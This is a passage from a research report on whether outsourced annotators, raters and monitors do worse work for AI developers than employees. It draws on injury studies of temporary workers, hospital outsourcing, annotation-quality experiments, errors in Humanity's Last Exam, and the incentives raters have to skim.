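The strongest evidence that temporary status matters little to injury rates comes from Spain, where about 31% of employees were temporary in 2002. *Associations between temporary employment and occupational injury* (Benavides, Benach and colleagues, 2006) examined 1.8 million injuries from 2000 and 2001. Temporary workers, here including people on fixed-term contracts and apprentices as well as agency workers, had 2.94 times the rate of non-fatal injuries of permanent workers. After adjustment for sex, age, occupation and time with the company, the ratio fell to 1.05, too close to 1 to count as a difference. For fatal injuries, it fell from 2.54 to 1.07. Adjusting for time with the company accounted for most of the drop in both cases.

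In the raw figures, injury rates varied more with time in the company than with type of contract. Permanent workers in their first six months had 156 injuries per 1,000 workers, more than four times the rate of 35 among those with over two years in the company. Temporary workers in their first six months had a rate of 185, only 19% higher than that of permanent newcomers. Among workers with over two years in the company, however, the temporary rate was 67, or 1.90 times the permanent rate, before any adjustment for occupation. After full adjustment, fatal accidents of a clearly work-related kind, such as falls from a height, were still 30% more common among temporary workers. Benavides and colleagues suggest that insecure workers may work at a faster pace.

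The fall from 2.94 to 1.05 does not prove that temporary contracts are harmless, because the contracts themselves may be why temporary workers are new. Researchers adjust for confounders, which affect both the type of contract and the risk of injury without being a result of the contract. Age is an example, since a contract does not change a worker's age. But a temporary contract can make a worker's tenure short, and short tenure can lead to an accident. Tenure is then part of how the contract causes harm, and adjusting for it removes that harm from the result. Benavides and colleagues recognized this and treated tenure and occupation as possible explanations of the higher risk rather than as confounders.

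Adjusting injury rates for tenure can hide a large increase in injuries caused by a switch to agency workers. Suppose newcomers have 150 injuries per 1,000 workers and experienced workers have 40, whatever their contract. If 15% of a plant's permanent staff are newcomers, the overall rate is 0.15 × 150 + 0.85 × 40, or 56.5. If the plant switches to agency workers and 80% of them are newcomers at any time, the rate rises to 0.80 × 150 + 0.20 × 40, or 128. The switch more than doubles the injury rate, but the ratio between the two workforces after adjusting for tenure is 1.

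The adjusted figure instead estimates what would happen if agency workers stayed as long as permanent ones, which may be more useful to someone writing a contract with a vendor. Part of the tenure gap could still be due to confounding, if people who would change jobs often anyway tend to take temporary work.

Evidence on contract length is suggestive because the employer sets the length in advance. *Precarious employment and occupational injuries in the digital age* (Marucci-Wellman, 2018) describes a study of 9,000 workers building a high-speed railway in Italy. Compared with workers on two-year contracts, those on 18-month contracts had 1.5 times the risk of injury, those on one-year contracts 1.7 times, and those on six-month contracts more than twice the risk. We would expect this steady rise if short contracts made injuries more likely, although the shorter contracts may also have been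 used for more dangerous phases of construction.

Earlier experience in an industry only partly offsets the higher injury risk of being new to a job. Bena, Giraudo and colleagues (2013), in *Job tenure and work injuries*, followed 58,271 Italian men in manual jobs across 115,277 contracts, with records of their earlier work in the same industry. Adjusted for that experience, injury rates were higher in the first six months of a job than after two years, by 41% among the youngest workers and 22% among those over 40. More than five years of earlier experience lowered the risk for men over 30. The study left out agency jobs because the records listed them under the agency's industry instead of the host's. It therefore shows the effect of being new under ordinary contracts, with no second employer involved.

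### Differences between kinds of temporary work

The wider literature is mixed. *Precarious employment and occupational accidents and injuries* (Koranyi, Jonsson and colleagues, 2018) reviewed studies from 1990 to 2017 and found 17 that met its standards. Ten linked some form of precarious work (insecure or poorly protected employment) to more injuries, four linked it to fewer, and three found no significant association.

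Much of the disagreement comes from grouping different work arrangements together. According to Marucci-Wellman, both studies of agency work in the review found higher risk, while only one of the six on temporary employment in general found a significant association. All four studies of people with several jobs found higher risk, three of them significantly. The evidence of higher risk is therefore stronger for arrangements that put an agency or subcontractor between the worker and the site than for fixed-term contracts, but the agency findings rest on only two studies. More recent reports are consistent with this but don't establish causes. Doorzaam's *Safer at work* (2025) cites Dutch Labor Inspectorate figures showing that temporary workers had accidents more often than permanent employees in 2024. *Perspectives on occupational safety and health and well-being in temporary agency work*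 (Kärkkäinen, Ylikahri and colleagues, 2025) notes that Finnish agency workers' accident rates exceeded the national average between 2010 and 2019.

Three larger or longer studies have appeared since the review. Kreshpaj, Wegman and colleagues (2022), in *Precarious employment and occupational injuries in Sweden between 2006 and 2014*, used registers covering 4.8 million people. Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Comparative analyses of occupational injuries among temporary agency worker and direct contract workers*, followed a Korean survey panel from 2009 to 2018. In Canada, a team led by Faraz Shahidi combined injury claims with labor force data for Ontario in *Is precarious employment an occupational hazard?*

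| Place | Group | Adjusted ratio (1 = comparison group) |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | All precarious workers | Men 0.65, women 0.77 |
| Sweden | Agency workers | Men 1.19, women 0.80 |
| Sweden | Three or more employers in at least three sectors | Men 1.25, women 1.10 |
| Korea | All agency workers | 0.92 (0.60–1.41) |
| Korea | Women in agency work | 2.13 (1.09–4.17) |
| Korea | Agency workers aged 19 to 34 | 2.74 (1.10–6.83) |
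| Ontario | Most precarious occupations | 2.82, or 2.00 after adjusting for physical demands and hazards |

In the Swedish study, precarious workers had a lower overall injury risk, which surprised the researchers. They had earlier found under-reporting to be 50% higher among precarious workers, but correcting for it hardly changed the result. The study's precariousness score also combines conditions that have opposite associations with injury. People in workplaces with little union bargaining had less than a third of the injury odds of those with the most, probably because dangerous workplaces tend to unionize and unionized ones report more of their injuries. A score that counts weak bargaining coverage as precarious will therefore make precarious work appear safer. The figures for agency work avoid this problem, and they show a modestly higher risk for men and a lower one for women. Kreshpaj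 and colleagues had no measure of tenure and counted anyone with less than three years at an employer as unstable, which groups people in their first week with people in their third year.

In Korea there was no overall difference in risk, but women in agency work had the higher risk, the opposite of the Swedish finding. The most likely reason is that agencies place men and women in different jobs in the two countries, though the intervals for the Korean subgroups are so wide that chance could account for much of those results.

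Ontario's ratio of 2.00 describes occupations rather than individual workers, although it looks like the strongest of the three. Institute for Work & Health's *Higher risk of work injuries found among those in precarious jobs* (2024) explains that the claims had no information on injured people's contracts. The researchers instead scored each occupation using survey answers on temporary jobs, low wages, irregular hours and unwanted part-time work. This method counts a permanent employee as precarious if their occupation is full of temporary workers. The result fits the view that bad conditions go with injuries, but it provides little evidence on whether working for an agency changes a person's risk within the same job.

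### The petrochemical industry and the fear of liability

Short assignments give host companies a reason to skimp on training. American liability law has given some of them a second reason, and the main evidence for this comes from petrochemical plants.

On October 23, 1989, flammable gas escaped from a reactor at a Phillips plant in Pasadena, Texas, and exploded, killing 23 people. A contractor's crew had been clearing a blocked pipe on the reactor. Investigators from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal safety regulator, found that someone had connected a valve's air hoses the wrong way round, so the valve was open when it should have been shut. They also faulted Phillips because the plant's procedure for the job left out a second barrier that the company's rules required. Better training might have helped the crew notice the reversed hoses, but Phillips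 was responsible for the missing barrier.

OSHA then commissioned the John Gray Institute at Lamar University in Texas to study contract labor. The institute's report, *Managing Workplace Safety and Health* (1991), found that contract workers in the industry had less experience, less safety training and more injuries than the plants' own employees. Industry groups disputed its methods and conclusions. Existing records could not easily settle the dispute, because a plant's injury log covered only its own employees and contractors kept separate logs for theirs.

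In *Job Safety and Contract Workers in the Petrochemical Industry* (1995), James Rebitzer, an economist who worked on the data, attributed the training gap to liability law. Under workers' compensation, injured employees receive fixed benefits and in return generally cannot sue their employer. A contractor's employee can still sue the plant. If the plant trained and supervised that person, a court may decide that it took on responsibility for the person's safety, or that it was a second employer with an employer's obligations. To reduce this risk, plants left training and supervision to the contractors. Rebitzer found that training and supervision by the host plant reduced accidents more than the same efforts by a contractor.

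This is the best evidence in the injury literature that an employment arrangement can cause worse training. The plant knew its own hazards and was better at teaching people about them, but outsourcing gave it a legal reason not to train the contract workers. Someone who thinks that good management is enough could answer that the liability rules were at fault, and that a legislature can change them. OSHA changed part of the arrangement in 1992. Its rule on hazardous chemical processes began to require plants to tell contractors about known dangers, check their safety records and keep a log of contract workers' injuries, but it left the duty to train with the contractor.

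AI companies have a similar incentive to limit training and supervision, because giving freelancers more of either would strengthen the argument, made in the lawsuits against Mercor, that the freelancers are really employees. It is unclear whether any vendor or developer has held back training for this reason. The risk is greatest where workers are nominally independent, since a vendor that openly employs its annotators doesn't have this reason to withhold training.

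### Hospital cleaners and agency nurses

Workplace accidents mostly injure the person who makes the mistake or that person's colleagues, while mistakes in AI oversight harm other people, such as the users of a badly trained model. Hospitals are a closer comparison, because poor cleaning and nursing harm patients.

Litwin, Avgar and Becker (2017), in *Superbugs versus Outsourced Cleaners*, linked California hospitals' infection records to their staffing and found more infections where an outside firm did the cleaning. In *Outsourcing cleaning services increases MRSA incidence* (2017), Toffolutti and colleagues compared 126 English hospital trusts and found that those with outsourced cleaning had more MRSA, a bacterium that resists common antibiotics. These trusts also spent less on cleaning and employed fewer cleaners per bed. *Cheap and Dirty*, by Elkomy, Cookson and Jones (2019), also found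 private cleaning in English hospitals to be cheaper and worse, but it covers nearly the same trusts and years, so it adds less evidence than an independent study would.

The pattern matches the economic argument of Hart and colleagues that a contractor cuts costs too far when the buyer bears the damage. It is much harder to specify in a contract how carefully someone mops a ward than how often. The shortage of cleaners per bed also suggests that a hospital could keep the contract but write a minimum number of cleaners into it. None of the three studies assigned hospitals to outsourcing at random, and hospitals under financial pressure may both outsource their cleaning and spend less on other things that prevent infection.

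Cleaning contracts have not always lowered quality. *The Determinants of Price and Quality in Competitively Tendered Contracts* (Domberger, Hall and Li, 1995) found that competitive bidding for cleaning contracts in Australia reduced prices while quality held up or improved. The study measured quality by how clean the premises were, which an inspector can see, but infections depend partly on surfaces that look clean and are not.

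Findings on agency nurses are more mixed. *Are Temporary Staff Associated with More Severe Emergency Department Medication Errors?* (Pham et al., 2011) examined error reports from American hospitals and found that errors involving temporary staff were more likely to reach the patient and cause harm. The reports don't show how often temporary staff made errors, because they leave out unreported errors and correctly given doses. They do suggest that newcomers' mistakes are harder to stop, perhaps because newcomers are less familiar with a department's checks.

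Aiken and colleagues (2013), in *Hospital Use of Agency-Employed Supplemental Nurses and Patient Mortality and Failure to Rescue*, studied hospitals in four American states. Hospitals that used more agency nurses had slightly higher death rates, but they also had worse working environments for nurses, and the association was no longer significant once the researchers accounted for this. This suggests that badly run hospitals lose their own nurses, hire agency nurses to replace them, and have more deaths because of problems the agency nurses did not cause. The same could be true of an AI developer that turns to contractors after mismanaging its own raters.

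English studies that follow individual patients or wards from day to day are less reassuring. Dall'Ora, Maruotti and Griffiths (2020), in *Temporary Staffing and Patient Death in Acute Care Hospitals*, found that a patient's risk of death rose by 12% for each day of heavy reliance on temporary registered nurses. Modest use showed no such effect. Zaranko and colleagues (2023), in *Nurse staffing and inpatient mortality in the English National Health Service*, found fewer deaths when more of a ward's regular registered nurses were on duty, but no such benefit from agency nurses. All of these nurses hold the same professional license, so basic qualifications cannot explain the gap, but knowledge of the ward, its patients and its staff might. Managers also call in agency nurses when a ward is already short of people, which would make agency nurses look less useful than they are.

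These results are easier to reconcile if the effect of agency nurses depends on what they replace. A few agency nurses who fill empty shifts on a well-run ward do no visible harm and probably some good, but a ward that relies on them for much of its care loses the people who know how it works. An AI developer could similarly bring in outside raters for a surge of work while keeping enough long-serving people on the project to answer questions and recognize unusual cases.

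### From physical work to judgments at a screen

The effect of being new is the finding most likely to hold for labeling and monitoring, but "new" here means new to the project, because an annotator has to learn each project's guidelines and the client's reasons for them. By this measure, a developer's employee who moves to an unfamiliar project is newer than a freelancer who has spent two years on one project. The Italian results suggest that experience on similar projects will help somewhat but won't make up the whole difference. The stop-and-start pattern of AI data work is therefore a concern in its own right.

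Workers may also learn less from experience in annotation than in construction. A construction worker who steps on a loose board finds out at once, but annotators may never hear that they misread a guideline, and can repeat the mistake for months with growing confidence. Their accuracy should improve with tenure only if someone returns corrected work to them, which a platform that merely rejects tasks does not do. Annotators also have less incentive to be careful, since a roofer who takes a shortcut risks injury, while a rater who takes one often saves time and loses nothing. For both reasons, injury studies could understate the problem for oversight.

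Other differences favor outsourced labeling. A vendor can give new annotators practice items with known answers and hold back their work until they pass. A second person can also correct a label before it reaches a model, whereas no later check can undo an injury. Mistakes in monitoring are harder to correct than mistakes in labeling, because a monitor who dismisses a dangerous conversation may close the case for good. Nursing, guarding and airport screening are closer comparisons for monitoring.

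Washington's injury ratio of 2.01 does not imply that agency workers make twice as many labeling errors, because it reflects physical hazards such as ladders, machinery and lifting as well as judgment. Every accident also adds to the total, whereas a majority vote can remove many labeling errors, unless the newcomers all learned the same mistake from the same hurried training.

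## How annotation quality compares across employment arrangements

Researchers can also measure labeling errors directly, by giving the same items to different groups of workers and comparing their labels. Most such studies compare one outsourced workforce with another, and the largest found that annotation companies produced far better labels than a crowdwork platform. Fewer studies include a developer's own employees, but those that do suggest that well-trained outside workers label almost as well.

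### Annotation companies and Mechanical Turk

The largest comparison, *Quality Assured* (Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues, 2024), uses video from keyhole surgery. Workers outlined every surgical instrument in each frame, producing 57,648 outlined images. The work came from 216 annotators and 34 QA workers at four annotation companies, and from 708 crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Only 234 frames allow a comparison between the companies and the platform. All five providers labeled each of these frames four times under each of three sets of instructions, which makes 14,040 images, or 25,272 with the versions that the companies' QA workers checked.

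About 20% of the images from Mechanical Turk were spam, meaning deliberately poor work submitted to collect the payment. An engineer who inspected every image found no spam from the companies. Each company's share of images without severe errors was also more than twice the platform's. Severe errors are missed instruments and outlines around things that aren't instruments. Spam explains only part of this gap. Removing it would multiply the platform's share by at most 1.25, so each company's share would still be more than 1.6 times as high.

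The crowdworkers had good records, too. They needed a 98% acceptance rate and more than 5,000 completed tasks to take part, while researchers usually ask for 95% and 100 tasks.

To measure the precision of an outline, the researchers used the Dice score, which compares it with a reference outline:

Dice score = 2 × shared area / (annotator's area + reference area)

Suppose an instrument covers 1,000 pixels and an annotator outlines 900 pixels, of which 800 are on the instrument. The score is 1,600/1,900, or 0.84. A perfect outline scores 1, and one that misses the instrument entirely scores 0. An outline that covers half of the instrument and nothing else scores 0.67. That was also the median score for images annotated on Mechanical Turk when workers had only short written instructions, while the companies' median was 0.93. Both medians come from the group's earlier paper, *Labeling instructions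 matter in biomedical image analysis* (Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues, 2022). The two papers have the same numbers of frames, crowdworkers and images, so they almost certainly analyze the same labels from one experiment.

In the earlier paper, the estimated odds of a severe error for a company annotator were 0.09 times those for a crowdworker (credible interval 0.06 to 0.12). The raw counts differ less. With the short instructions, the median company made 307 severe errors and the platform made 549. The odds ratio is more extreme partly because the statistical model compares workers on the same image, and some images are easy or hard for almost everyone.

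The companies also charged less, between 24.5% and 81.5% of what the same images cost on Mechanical Turk, with a median saving of 61.1%. Since they also delivered more than twice the share of good images, a company with the median price charged less than a fifth as much per good image. Some of the saving probably reflects lower wages, because the companies' annotators worked in low-cost countries and the researchers tried to pay the crowdworkers fairly.

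The study compared two outsourced groups and included no employees of an AI developer, so it can't show whether outsourcing lowers quality. It does show that quality varies greatly between kinds of outsourcing.

The reason the companies did better is less clear, because they differed from the platform in several ways at once. Their annotators were mostly full-time employees at a shared site, and labeling was their main source of income. Each of them labeled 72 images, compared with four for each crowdworker, so they could apply what they learned from the instructions to 18 times as many images. The two groups also used different software. The crowdworkers had generally been labeling for longer, so length of career does not explain the companies' better results. This fits the idea that experience on the current project is what counts.

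The researchers refused to answer questions about the instructions, which may have narrowed the quality gap between company staff and anonymous crowdworkers by removing an advantage that staff normally have. They also gave no qualifying test, which may have widened the gap, because a short test might have kept out some of the spammers.

Tim Rädsch, the earlier paper's lead author, had worked for understand.ai, a German firm that supplied the paper's annotations and part of its funding. Annotation companies gain if clients leave Mechanical Turk. But the team also published a finding that is awkward for these companies, which makes a bias in their favor less likely.

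### Instructions and quality assurance

The companies' internal QA did little to improve annotation quality, although an experienced colleague reviewed every image. When annotators and reviewers had one of the two longer sets of instructions, QA left the median Dice score unchanged at two companies and raised it by less than 2% at the other two.

Better instructions helped far more. The shortest set had seven slides and 168 words. A second set had 446 words and described unusual cases, and a third had 961 words and added pictures. The table shows the share of images with at least one severe error under the shortest and fullest sets.

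| Company | Short text, before QA | Short text, after QA | Text and pictures, before QA | Text and pictures, after QA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 17% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 22% | 28% | 14% | 11% |
| 3 | 21% | 19% | 16% | 12% |
| 4 | 18% | 17% | 9% | 9% |

At every company, unreviewed labels from annotators whose instructions included pictures had fewer severe errors than reviewed labels from annotators who had only short text instructions. Company 2's reviewers made the labels worse when they had only the short text.

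Longer text without pictures brought no significant improvement, although the professional annotators the team surveyed had expected it to help. With pictures, the odds of a severe error were 0.37 times those with the short text (credible interval 0.28 to 0.50). The pictures may not explain all of this improvement, because the set with pictures also had more than twice as many words as the longer text without them.

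Adding pictures to the longer text instructions cut severe errors by a median of 34% among annotation company staff and by 14% among Mechanical Turk crowdworkers. A crowdworker who will label only four images has little reason to study 16 slides of instructions. A developer that invests in good instructions may therefore get more for its money from an annotation company than from a crowdsourcing platform.

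QA probably did so little because the reviewers had the same instructions as the annotators and could not ask the client what it wanted. A reviewer can catch a colleague's careless mistake but will tend to misread the instructions in the same way. Consistent with this, QA was more likely to improve the labels on images with dark, overlapping or partly hidden instruments, where a second look can reveal something the first person missed. Rädsch and colleagues suggest concentrating QA on such images. The number of corrections is a poor guide to the quality of the result. Company 1's reviewers changed about one image in three and Company 4's only one in ten, yet Company 4 delivered better labels under both longer sets of instructions.

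These results come from one task, and reviewers who can talk to the client may do better. Still, the results give developers reason to doubt that a vendor's QA will make up for vague instructions.

Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, offer a useful way to think about which problems a change of workforce can fix. Drawing on 132 publications and ten interviews with researchers who had worked on annotation projects, they separate five sources of bad labels:

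- Error: the annotator did not follow the instructions.
- Ambiguity: the instructions do not settle what the label should be.
- Impossibility: the data do not contain enough information to decide.
- Subjectivity: the label depends on the annotator's values or opinions.
- Identity: the annotator is the wrong kind of person for the purpose, such as an AI model standing in for people whose preferences a developer wants to know.

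More careful annotators will make fewer errors, but they can't resolve ambiguous instructions unless they can ask the client. Managers can easily mistake the effects of ambiguity for annotator error. Harvey and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which managers treated widespread disagreement between annotators as error and refused to pay many of them, although disagreement on that scale usually means that the instructions are ambiguous or the items are impossible to label. Replacing those annotators with employees would not have solved the problem.

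All ten interviewees found it hard to decide whether to use experts, crowdworkers, AI or a mixture. Most thought human experts were the best choice but could not regularly afford them.

Published datasets offer little help in comparing annotation quality across employment arrangements. Klie and colleagues judged quality management to be good or excellent in most of the papers they examined and subpar in 30%. Few of the papers mention a pilot study, and many of the error checks used samples too small to support a firm conclusion. Many dataset makers also don't report who did the annotation, so we can't sort datasets by workforce and compare their error rates. Later researchers estimated that 5.8% of the labels are wrong in ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs, and up to 30% in GoEmotions, a collection of comments labeled by emotion. With error rates varying this widely, differences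 in task difficulty could easily hide an effect of the workforce.

### Employees and crowdworkers at Bing

The most informative comparison that includes employees comes from Microsoft's search engine, Bing. *Large language models can accurately predict searcher preferences* (2023) summarizes the company's experience using people and a language model to judge how well web pages answer a search. The researchers could check these judgments against ratings from people who had made the searches. The table compares each group with Bing's general pool of crowdworkers, who had minimal training but some quality control.

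| Who labels | Accuracy | Cost | Output in a given time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical crowdworkers | Baseline | 1 | 1 |
| Best crowdworkers | 19% higher | 5 times | 1/15 |
| Employees | 24% higher | 8 times | 1/100 |
| GPT-4 | 28% higher | 1/20 | 10 times |

The "best crowdworkers" had been recruited and trained for this type of problem and worked under close supervision. They closed about four-fifths of the gap between typical crowdworkers and employees. If typical crowdworkers were right 65% of the time, for example, the best crowdworkers would be right about 77% of the time and employees about 81%. A developer who compared only typical crowdworkers with employees might blame outsourcing for a difference that mostly disappears with selection, training and supervision.

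The remaining difference might not come from employment either. Most of the employees were scientists and engineers who worked on measuring search quality, so they knew the purpose of the labels unusually well. Microsoft's employees and contractors also provided some of the reference ratings during their own searches, which could favor judges with similar habits. The figures summarize one company's experience and have no margins of error. The researchers warn that the results depend on Bing's particular contracts and training.

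Even so, this is good evidence that management matters more than employment status. It also shows that good management costs money, since the best crowdworkers cost five times as much as typical ones. A developer that outsources mainly to save money may not pay for the kind of outsourcing that performs well.

GPT-4, long since overtaken by newer models, did better than the employees, so even they were well short of perfect.

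Working conditions also affect how accurate the same person is from hour to hour. *The Crowd is Made of People* (Thomas, Kazai and colleagues, 2022), a study of large-scale crowd labeling, found that judgments changed with fatigue, time of day and switching between tasks. Workers also gave too much weight to things they had seen earlier, which is called anchoring, and favored the left side of the screen. Employees presumably have these weaknesses too. Raters share the bias toward the left, but a developer can prevent most of the harm by showing each answer on the left half the time, whoever does the rating.

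Supervision may matter for similar reasons. The Bing researchers cite a study by Damessie and colleagues in which people judged again whether 120 documents were relevant to a search. Agreement with the original judgments, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from 0.24 to 0.52 among crowdworkers and was 0.58 among workers in a controlled laboratory. In another study, two groups of trained assessors reached a kappa of 0.52 with each other, the same as the best crowdworkers.

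### Agreement with the people who set the task

An employee may have written the instructions or work beside the person who did. *Relevance assessment* (Bailey, Craswell and colleagues, 2008) tested how much this closeness matters by comparing three types of judge. "Gold" judges were experts in the search task and had written the search topics. "Silver" judges were experts who had not written the topics, and "bronze" judges were not experts and had not written the topics.

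The three groups agreed little about which documents were relevant, but using one group's judgments instead of another's only slightly changed the scores and rankings of competing search systems. These changes were consistent, and Bailey and colleagues concluded that bronze judges may not be able to replace experts who know the topic.

Rankings of systems can stay stable even when assessors disagree a lot, because random errors cancel out over many searches. In work by Ellen Voorhees that the Bing researchers cite, rankings based on different assessors' labels had a Kendall's tau correlation of 0.94, which means only about 3% of pairs of systems switched order. A developer comparing the average quality of two models can therefore tolerate more disagreement than one deciding whether a single conversation is dangerous.

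Bailey's study compared groups that differed in knowledge, not employment, so its evidence about employment is indirect. It suggests that employees have an advantage when they set the task, but that an employee from another department may have none. A developer could give outside workers some of this advantage by letting them talk to whoever wrote the instructions.

OpenAI's early work on preference comparisons shows that hired labelers can closely match researchers. In its 2020 paper on training models to summarize text, labelers agreed with the company's researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. The 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, reports similar agreement among about 40 contractors whom OpenAI hired through Upwork and Scale AI. Those whose choices trained the model agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and a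 separate group whose choices OpenAI did not use for training did so about 77% of the time.

Guessing between two answers would produce 50% agreement, so 73% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.46. The researchers were no more consistent with each other than the contractors were. But OpenAI selected its InstructGPT contractors partly because their answers matched those of its researchers, so we should expect high agreement. The figures show that a developer can find outside workers who share its staff's judgment, though these workers may also share the staff's blind spots.

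### Errors in questions written by experts

The professionals developers now hire for difficult work probably make fewer errors of some kinds, but the history of Humanity's Last Exam shows that experts can still produce many wrong answers when nobody rewards or checks accuracy.

*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) describes how Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, built an exam of 2,500 hard academic questions for testing AI models. Nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees, wrote the questions. The organizers offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper.

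Each question was tested on the leading AI models of the time. An exact-answer question qualified only if every model got it wrong, and a multiple-choice question only if all but one did. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 qualifying questions. Reviewers with graduate degrees then helped contributors improve them, but the organizers did not expect the reviewers to verify each solution in full.

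FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, later used one of its agents and outside experts to audit the 321 chemistry and biology questions that had no images. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. The remaining 20% depended on interpretation. One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the official answer was oganesson. Scientists have made only a handful of oganesson atoms, and theory predicts that the element is a solid.

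The organizers then ran their own review of biology, chemistry and health questions and found that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. The figure rises to 25% if one dissenting expert is enough to count a question as doubtful, so the counting method may explain a good part of the difference from FutureHouse's result. The organizers argue that a single reviewer is not enough, because in several cases one reviewer knew of an old paper or basic concept that the others had missed. They add that some answers come from contributors' own experiments and are hard to confirm in the literature. This is a fair reason to use several reviewers, but it also makes it hard for outsiders to tell some of the exam's unusual insights from its mistakes.

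The organizers estimate that experts disagree with 15.4% of the answers across the whole public exam. They based this on a sample of 200 questions that students from top American universities tried to solve. With a sample of that size, the true rate could be about five percentage points higher or lower.

Accepting only questions that the models got wrong probably made the problem much worse. If a contributor submits a wrong answer, a model that answers correctly is marked wrong, and the question passes. Roughly 19% of attempts passed. If those included every question with a wrong answer, contributors could have been wrong in only 3% of attempts and still produced an exam with errors in about 15% of its questions. This rough calculation assumes that later review removed good and bad questions at the same rate, and it doesn't account for attempts that were revisions of the same question.

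FutureHouse released a smaller, vetted set of questions, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. Scale AI offered rewards to people who found major errors, which gave experts a reason to check answers as well as to write hard questions. In their paper, the exam's makers also announced HLE-Rolling, a version they would update regularly with corrections and new questions. They have since released HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions. The testing firm Artificial Analysis reported results on it in *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5* (2026).

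The errors matter more as models improve. If 15% of the official answers are wrong, a model that is always right will score about 85%. This made little difference when the best models scored below 10%. But if a model scored 75%, wrong official answers could account for more than half of the points it missed, unless corrections had already removed most of these errors.

None of this shows that outside experts are less accurate than employees, because no employees wrote questions under the same rules. A developer that gave its own scientists bonuses for questions its models got wrong, and did not check the scientists' answers, would probably get many wrong answers too. A vendor that pays freelance experts only for prompts that a model fails runs the same risk.

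### The missing experiment

No published study seems to have varied the employment arrangement while keeping the task, pay and instructions the same. A developer could run such a study by recruiting one pool of applicants and randomly assigning them to work as its own employees, agency staff, vendor staff or freelancers. Random assignment matters because people who want a permanent job may differ from those who prefer freelance work.

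To compare employment arrangements, researchers would give all annotators the same hourly pay, training, software, workload and access to the author of the instructions. They would mix in items with known answers and compare error rates over several months. They would also need to hide these items well. Rädsch and colleagues ran their study through a software company's normal stream of projects because they feared that annotation companies would make a special effort if they knew about it.

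The experiment would not have to be enormous. If σ is the standard deviation of workers' measured error rates and d is the difference we want to detect, the number of workers needed in each group is roughly:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / d²

Suppose workers average 10% errors, their true error rates have a standard deviation of four percentage points, and each labels 500 test items. Chance variation in the items raises the standard deviation of measured error rates to about 4.2 points. At the usual 5% significance level, an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of two points would then require about 70 workers per group, or 280 for four arrangements. Giving each worker many more items would barely reduce this number, because most of the variation is between people.

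Crowdwork would be the hardest arrangement to include, because a crowdworker with a fixed hourly wage, a trainer and a known supervisor is no longer much like a crowdworker. For freelancers, the main obstacle may be the legal risk of training and supervising them like employees, which the lawsuits against Mercor have raised.

A second round could keep the random assignment but let pay, training and length of service differ as they usually do. If error rates were similar in the first round but differed in the second, the usual conditions of outsourced work would be the cause. If they already differed in the first round, better contracts with vendors would not be enough.

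A developer that can't run the full experiment could still compare the two groups when it moves a project between a vendor and its own staff. For a few weeks, both groups could label the same hidden test items from the same instructions. The workers would not be a random sample, but the developer would at least know whether the new group was better before dismissing the old one.

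## Pay, checking and the labeling errors that reach a model

Bing's best crowdworkers cost five times as much as typical ones. Careful work takes time, and the terms of the job determine who pays for that time. The terms also affect whether workers make random mistakes or the same ones.

### What a rater gains and risks by skimming

Suppose a platform pays $2 for comparing two chatbot answers, however long the rater takes. Reading both answers carefully takes six minutes and skimming them takes two, so a careful rater earns $20 an hour and a skimmer earns $60. If the platform checks 5% of tasks and 30% of skimmed judgments are wrong, it has a 0.05 × 0.30 = 1.5% chance of finding an error in each skimmed task. Its chance of finding at least one error in n skimmed tasks is 1 − 0.985ⁿ, or about 26% for 20 tasks and 78% for 100. A rater who skims for an afternoon is therefore less likely to be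 caught than one who skims for weeks.

The threat also depends on what the rater would lose. Skimming one more task saves four minutes, worth $1.33 at the careful rate. Let V be what it is worth to the rater to keep this work instead of turning to the next best option. Skimming pays if:

0.015 × V < $1.33

That is true whenever V is below about $89. A freelancer whose project will probably end tomorrow may have less than that at stake, especially if another platform offers similar tasks, while someone with a steady job and a pension has far more. But some insecure workers also have a lot to lose. The Venezuelan worker who bought her insulin with her platform income had a strong reason not to skim, and an equally strong reason to give whatever answer the platform expected.

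Even careful raters make mistakes, so one error doesn't prove that a rater is skimming. The table shows how often the platform would remove each kind of rater under two rules if careful raters were wrong 5% of the time.

| Rule | Skimmer, 20 tasks | Skimmer, 100 tasks | Careful rater, 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove after one error | 26% | 78% | 22% |
| Remove after two errors | 4% | 44% | 3% |

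The strict rule removes more than a fifth of the platform's careful raters every hundred tasks. The lenient rule is fairer, but on a short project it removes almost nobody.

Vendors sometimes remove the wrong people. In 2025 Business Insider found that Scale AI kept project files in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* describes the leak, which included lists that marked contractors as "high quality" or "cheating" and named others as "mistakenly banned". Such mistakes are unfair, and they also weaken deterrence, because raters who expect to lose their accounts eventually, however good their work is, have less reason to take care.

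More checking helps, and it need not cost much. Tseng and colleagues mention checking crowdworkers with "gold" tasks, items with known answers hidden among the ordinary ones. If a fifth of the tasks in the example were gold, the chance of detection would rise to 6% per skimmed task and 71% over 20 skimmed tasks. A rater with more than $22 at stake would then do better to read carefully. Gold tasks suit questions with clear answers, because a rater who disagrees with the official answer on a close comparison between two decent essays may just have different taste.

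### Pay by the task and pay by the hour

Raising pay per task has an uncertain effect on quality because it makes the job more worth keeping but also increases the reward for skimming. Mason and Watts tested this on Amazon Mechanical Turk in *Financial Incentives and the "Performance of Crowds"* (2009). Workers who earned more per task did more tasks but were no more accurate. They also thought their work was worth more, so the higher rate did not feel generous. Paying workers for completing a quota produced better work than an equivalent piece rate, and cost less.

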